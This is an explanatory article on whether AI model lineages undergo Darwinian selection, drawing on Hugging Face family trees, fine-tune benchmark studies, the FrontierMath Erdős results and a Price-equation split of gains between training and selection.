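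Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only if many children make the same change. Suppose a share m of the children change a trait, all to the same new value. A child then matches its parent on that trait with probability 1 − m and matches a sibling with probability m² + (1 − m)², so siblings match more often only when m is above one half. A few such traits can be enough to make siblings more similar overall. For example, suppose a model has ten traits, and 90% of its children change two of them in the same way, while each of the other eight has a 5% chance of changing at random. A child will share 7.8 traits with its parent on average and 8.9 with a sibling.

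Language support is probably a trait of this kind. Large base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes usually list one or a few, most often English. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 pairs, mostly changing from restrictive licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went in the same direction. The task label changed in 23% of pairs, again mostly in one direction.

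Shared changes like these belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. A whole family can shift towards English and permissive licences even if every model has the same number of offspring. Some of this shift may happen without any developer choosing it. About 30% of descendants have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning software. Siblings made with the same software probably get some of the same tags from it.

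Similar metadata does not show that two models have similar capabilities. A developer can change a licence without touching the weights, and a fine-tune that has lost half its mathematical ability can keep all its parent's tags. Developers' descriptions of their models are not much more helpful. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) evaluated 500 models that classify the sentiment of text and found that about 88% of the developers had overstated their models' performance.

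### Do abilities run in families?

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, looked at test scores instead. They took 2,934 models from a public leaderboard and predicted a model's results by averaging those of the models it came from. For 200 test models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the real scores. Part of this is simply size, since a fine-tune normally has as many weights as its parent and larger models tend to score higher. Among descendants of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.37, and with only 18 test models it could be due to chance. (A low correlation within a family doesn't mean that little is inherited. If most of the models have the same parent, its score can't explain the differences between them.)

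Tamura and colleagues conclude that specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay closer to the parents' level than instruction-following does. In the Qwen family, the correlation was 0.61 on a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.18 on a test of instruction-following. But in the larger and more varied group, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.37, so this difference may not hold generally.

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) compared descendants directly with the official versions of their base models. They gave about 2,000 models from four families the same 2,500 questions on knowledge, reasoning, programming and school mathematics.

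| Family | Best official version | Randomly chosen model | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3% | 60.1% | 74.7% |

A typical model scored 11 to 18 points below the official version, so there was no gain on average. Kahana and colleagues describe most uploads as low-quality or broken. Some of the low scores may also come from the test, which allowed only 50 tokens for a multiple-choice answer and would have cut off a model that reasoned before answering.

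The best descendant scored higher than the official version in every family. Kahana and colleagues chose each winner using the same questions that gave its score, so the leads of 0.8 and 1.6 points in the Qwen families could be luck. Luck can't explain Mistral's 14-point lead or the Llama family's rise from 83.2% to 96.0% on 500 mathematics questions. These look like real gains over the best founder, unless the winning fine-tunes were trained on the test questions. Many separate developers produced the new variation through further training, and the researchers selected among the resulting models afterwards.

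Hugging Face users had mostly not found these models. Only 0.0015% of the site's models receive 95% of all downloads, and over 90% of the overlooked top performers had no documentation of the skill they were best at. Few people are likely to build on a model they have never heard of, so this obscurity weakens selection for ability. Some selection remains, because the popular official versions still outscored between 78% and 95% of the models tested in their families, though not the best ones.

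### The argument that model lineages evolve

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* uses a mathematical argument to make a more ambitious claim about lineages. It treats a whole trained model as the organism, so training within a single run counts as development, like the growth of one animal. A descendant can inherit its parent's architecture, dataset or training recipe instead of its weights, so the argument can cover a new model that a company trains from scratch. Lineages meet Lewontin's three conditions if developers are more likely to copy, fine-tune or distil the models that do well in use.

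Predicting where selection will lead requires stronger assumptions. Developers must choose parents in proportion to their success, and a model's success must not depend on which rivals exist. The environment, meaning the mix of tasks on which people judge models, must also stay roughly the same. If developers judge models on school mathematics one year and on long programming tasks the next, the first year's winning lineage may have no advantage in the second. When these assumptions hold, the population behaves much as in Harris's QF model, and selection pushes it towards the best design that the available changes can reach.

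The paper acknowledges that engineers direct the changes to real models, by seeing failures and designing improvements, and that ideas spread between companies. It treats both as harmless to the theory because they can speed up the search without changing where it ends up. That seems right about where the search ends up, but if engineers' improvements account for most of the progress, lineages could satisfy every Darwinian condition while selection contributed very little.

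The paper considers its assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market, and doesn't claim that the market meets them. In one experiment, tiny language models inherited a training recipe that set how much of their training code included brackets. Selection favoured models that predicted correctly bracketed code better than scrambled code. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The starting average of nearly one half suggests that some founders already had bracket-rich recipes. If so, selection may have raised the average without producing recipes outside the founders' range.

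### Two open problems and a newer model

Companies that build the most capable models publish few details of the models' ancestry, but outsiders can give successive models the same test. Epoch AI did this with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

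At this budget, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems when Epoch AI made the test, so GPT-6 Astra can't have memorised the solutions.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes were repeatable. Counting further attempts that Epoch AI made outside the official test, it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The evidence about the earlier models is weaker because each had only one attempt at each problem. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would fail both 25% of the time, although four such models would all fail both only 0.4% of the time.

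The earlier models might also do better with more money. GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI gave it larger budgets and repeated attempts. An earlier model might also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

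None of this shows how much selection contributed. The Claude models come from a different company, so they are GPT-6 Astra's competitors rather than its parents. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are better candidates for ancestors, but outsiders can't tell from a version number whether a model inherited weights, data or only a method from the one before. Developers typically change the training data, compute, architecture and training methods between releases. They almost certainly also compare checkpoints and discard some, but the final scores combine all of these effects.

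### Separating selection from training

Suppose a company's old model has a true score of 50. The company trains eight candidates from it and releases one that scores 60. The Price equation divides the gain differently depending on how the other seven did:

| Average of all eight candidates | Released model | Gain from training | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| 52 | 60 | 2 | 8 |

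An outsider who sees only the two released models sees the score rise from 50 to 60 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they also need the scores of the discarded candidates, including the runs that failed early.

The calculation also requires knowing each model's real parents. Public records of parentage are unreliable because they include only the links that uploaders chose to record, and Laufer and colleagues had no other links to use. A complete ancestry would also list merges and any stronger model whose answers were included in the training data. Otherwise, what a model learned from a stronger model outside the family would look like an improvement within the family.

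Parent models and their descendants must then be tested on the same questions, with the same budget and number of attempts. The selected model needs a second test on new questions, because its winning score is likely to be inflated. To detect newly solved tasks, the company would have to report results for each problem and include the discarded variants, since one of them may already have solved a problem that later appears to be newly solved.

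Researchers could use these records to divide the gain in a single round. The division becomes less clear over several rounds, because the chosen model is also the starting point for the next round of training. A discarded candidate might have caught up after the same training. A company that kept the discarded weights could check this by training some of them further and comparing the results.

Researchers could start by giving the same tests to several generations of public models in the Hugging Face trees. They could then see whether higher-scoring models have more children, and whether children tend to score above or below their parents. The data would still exclude variants that nobody uploaded.
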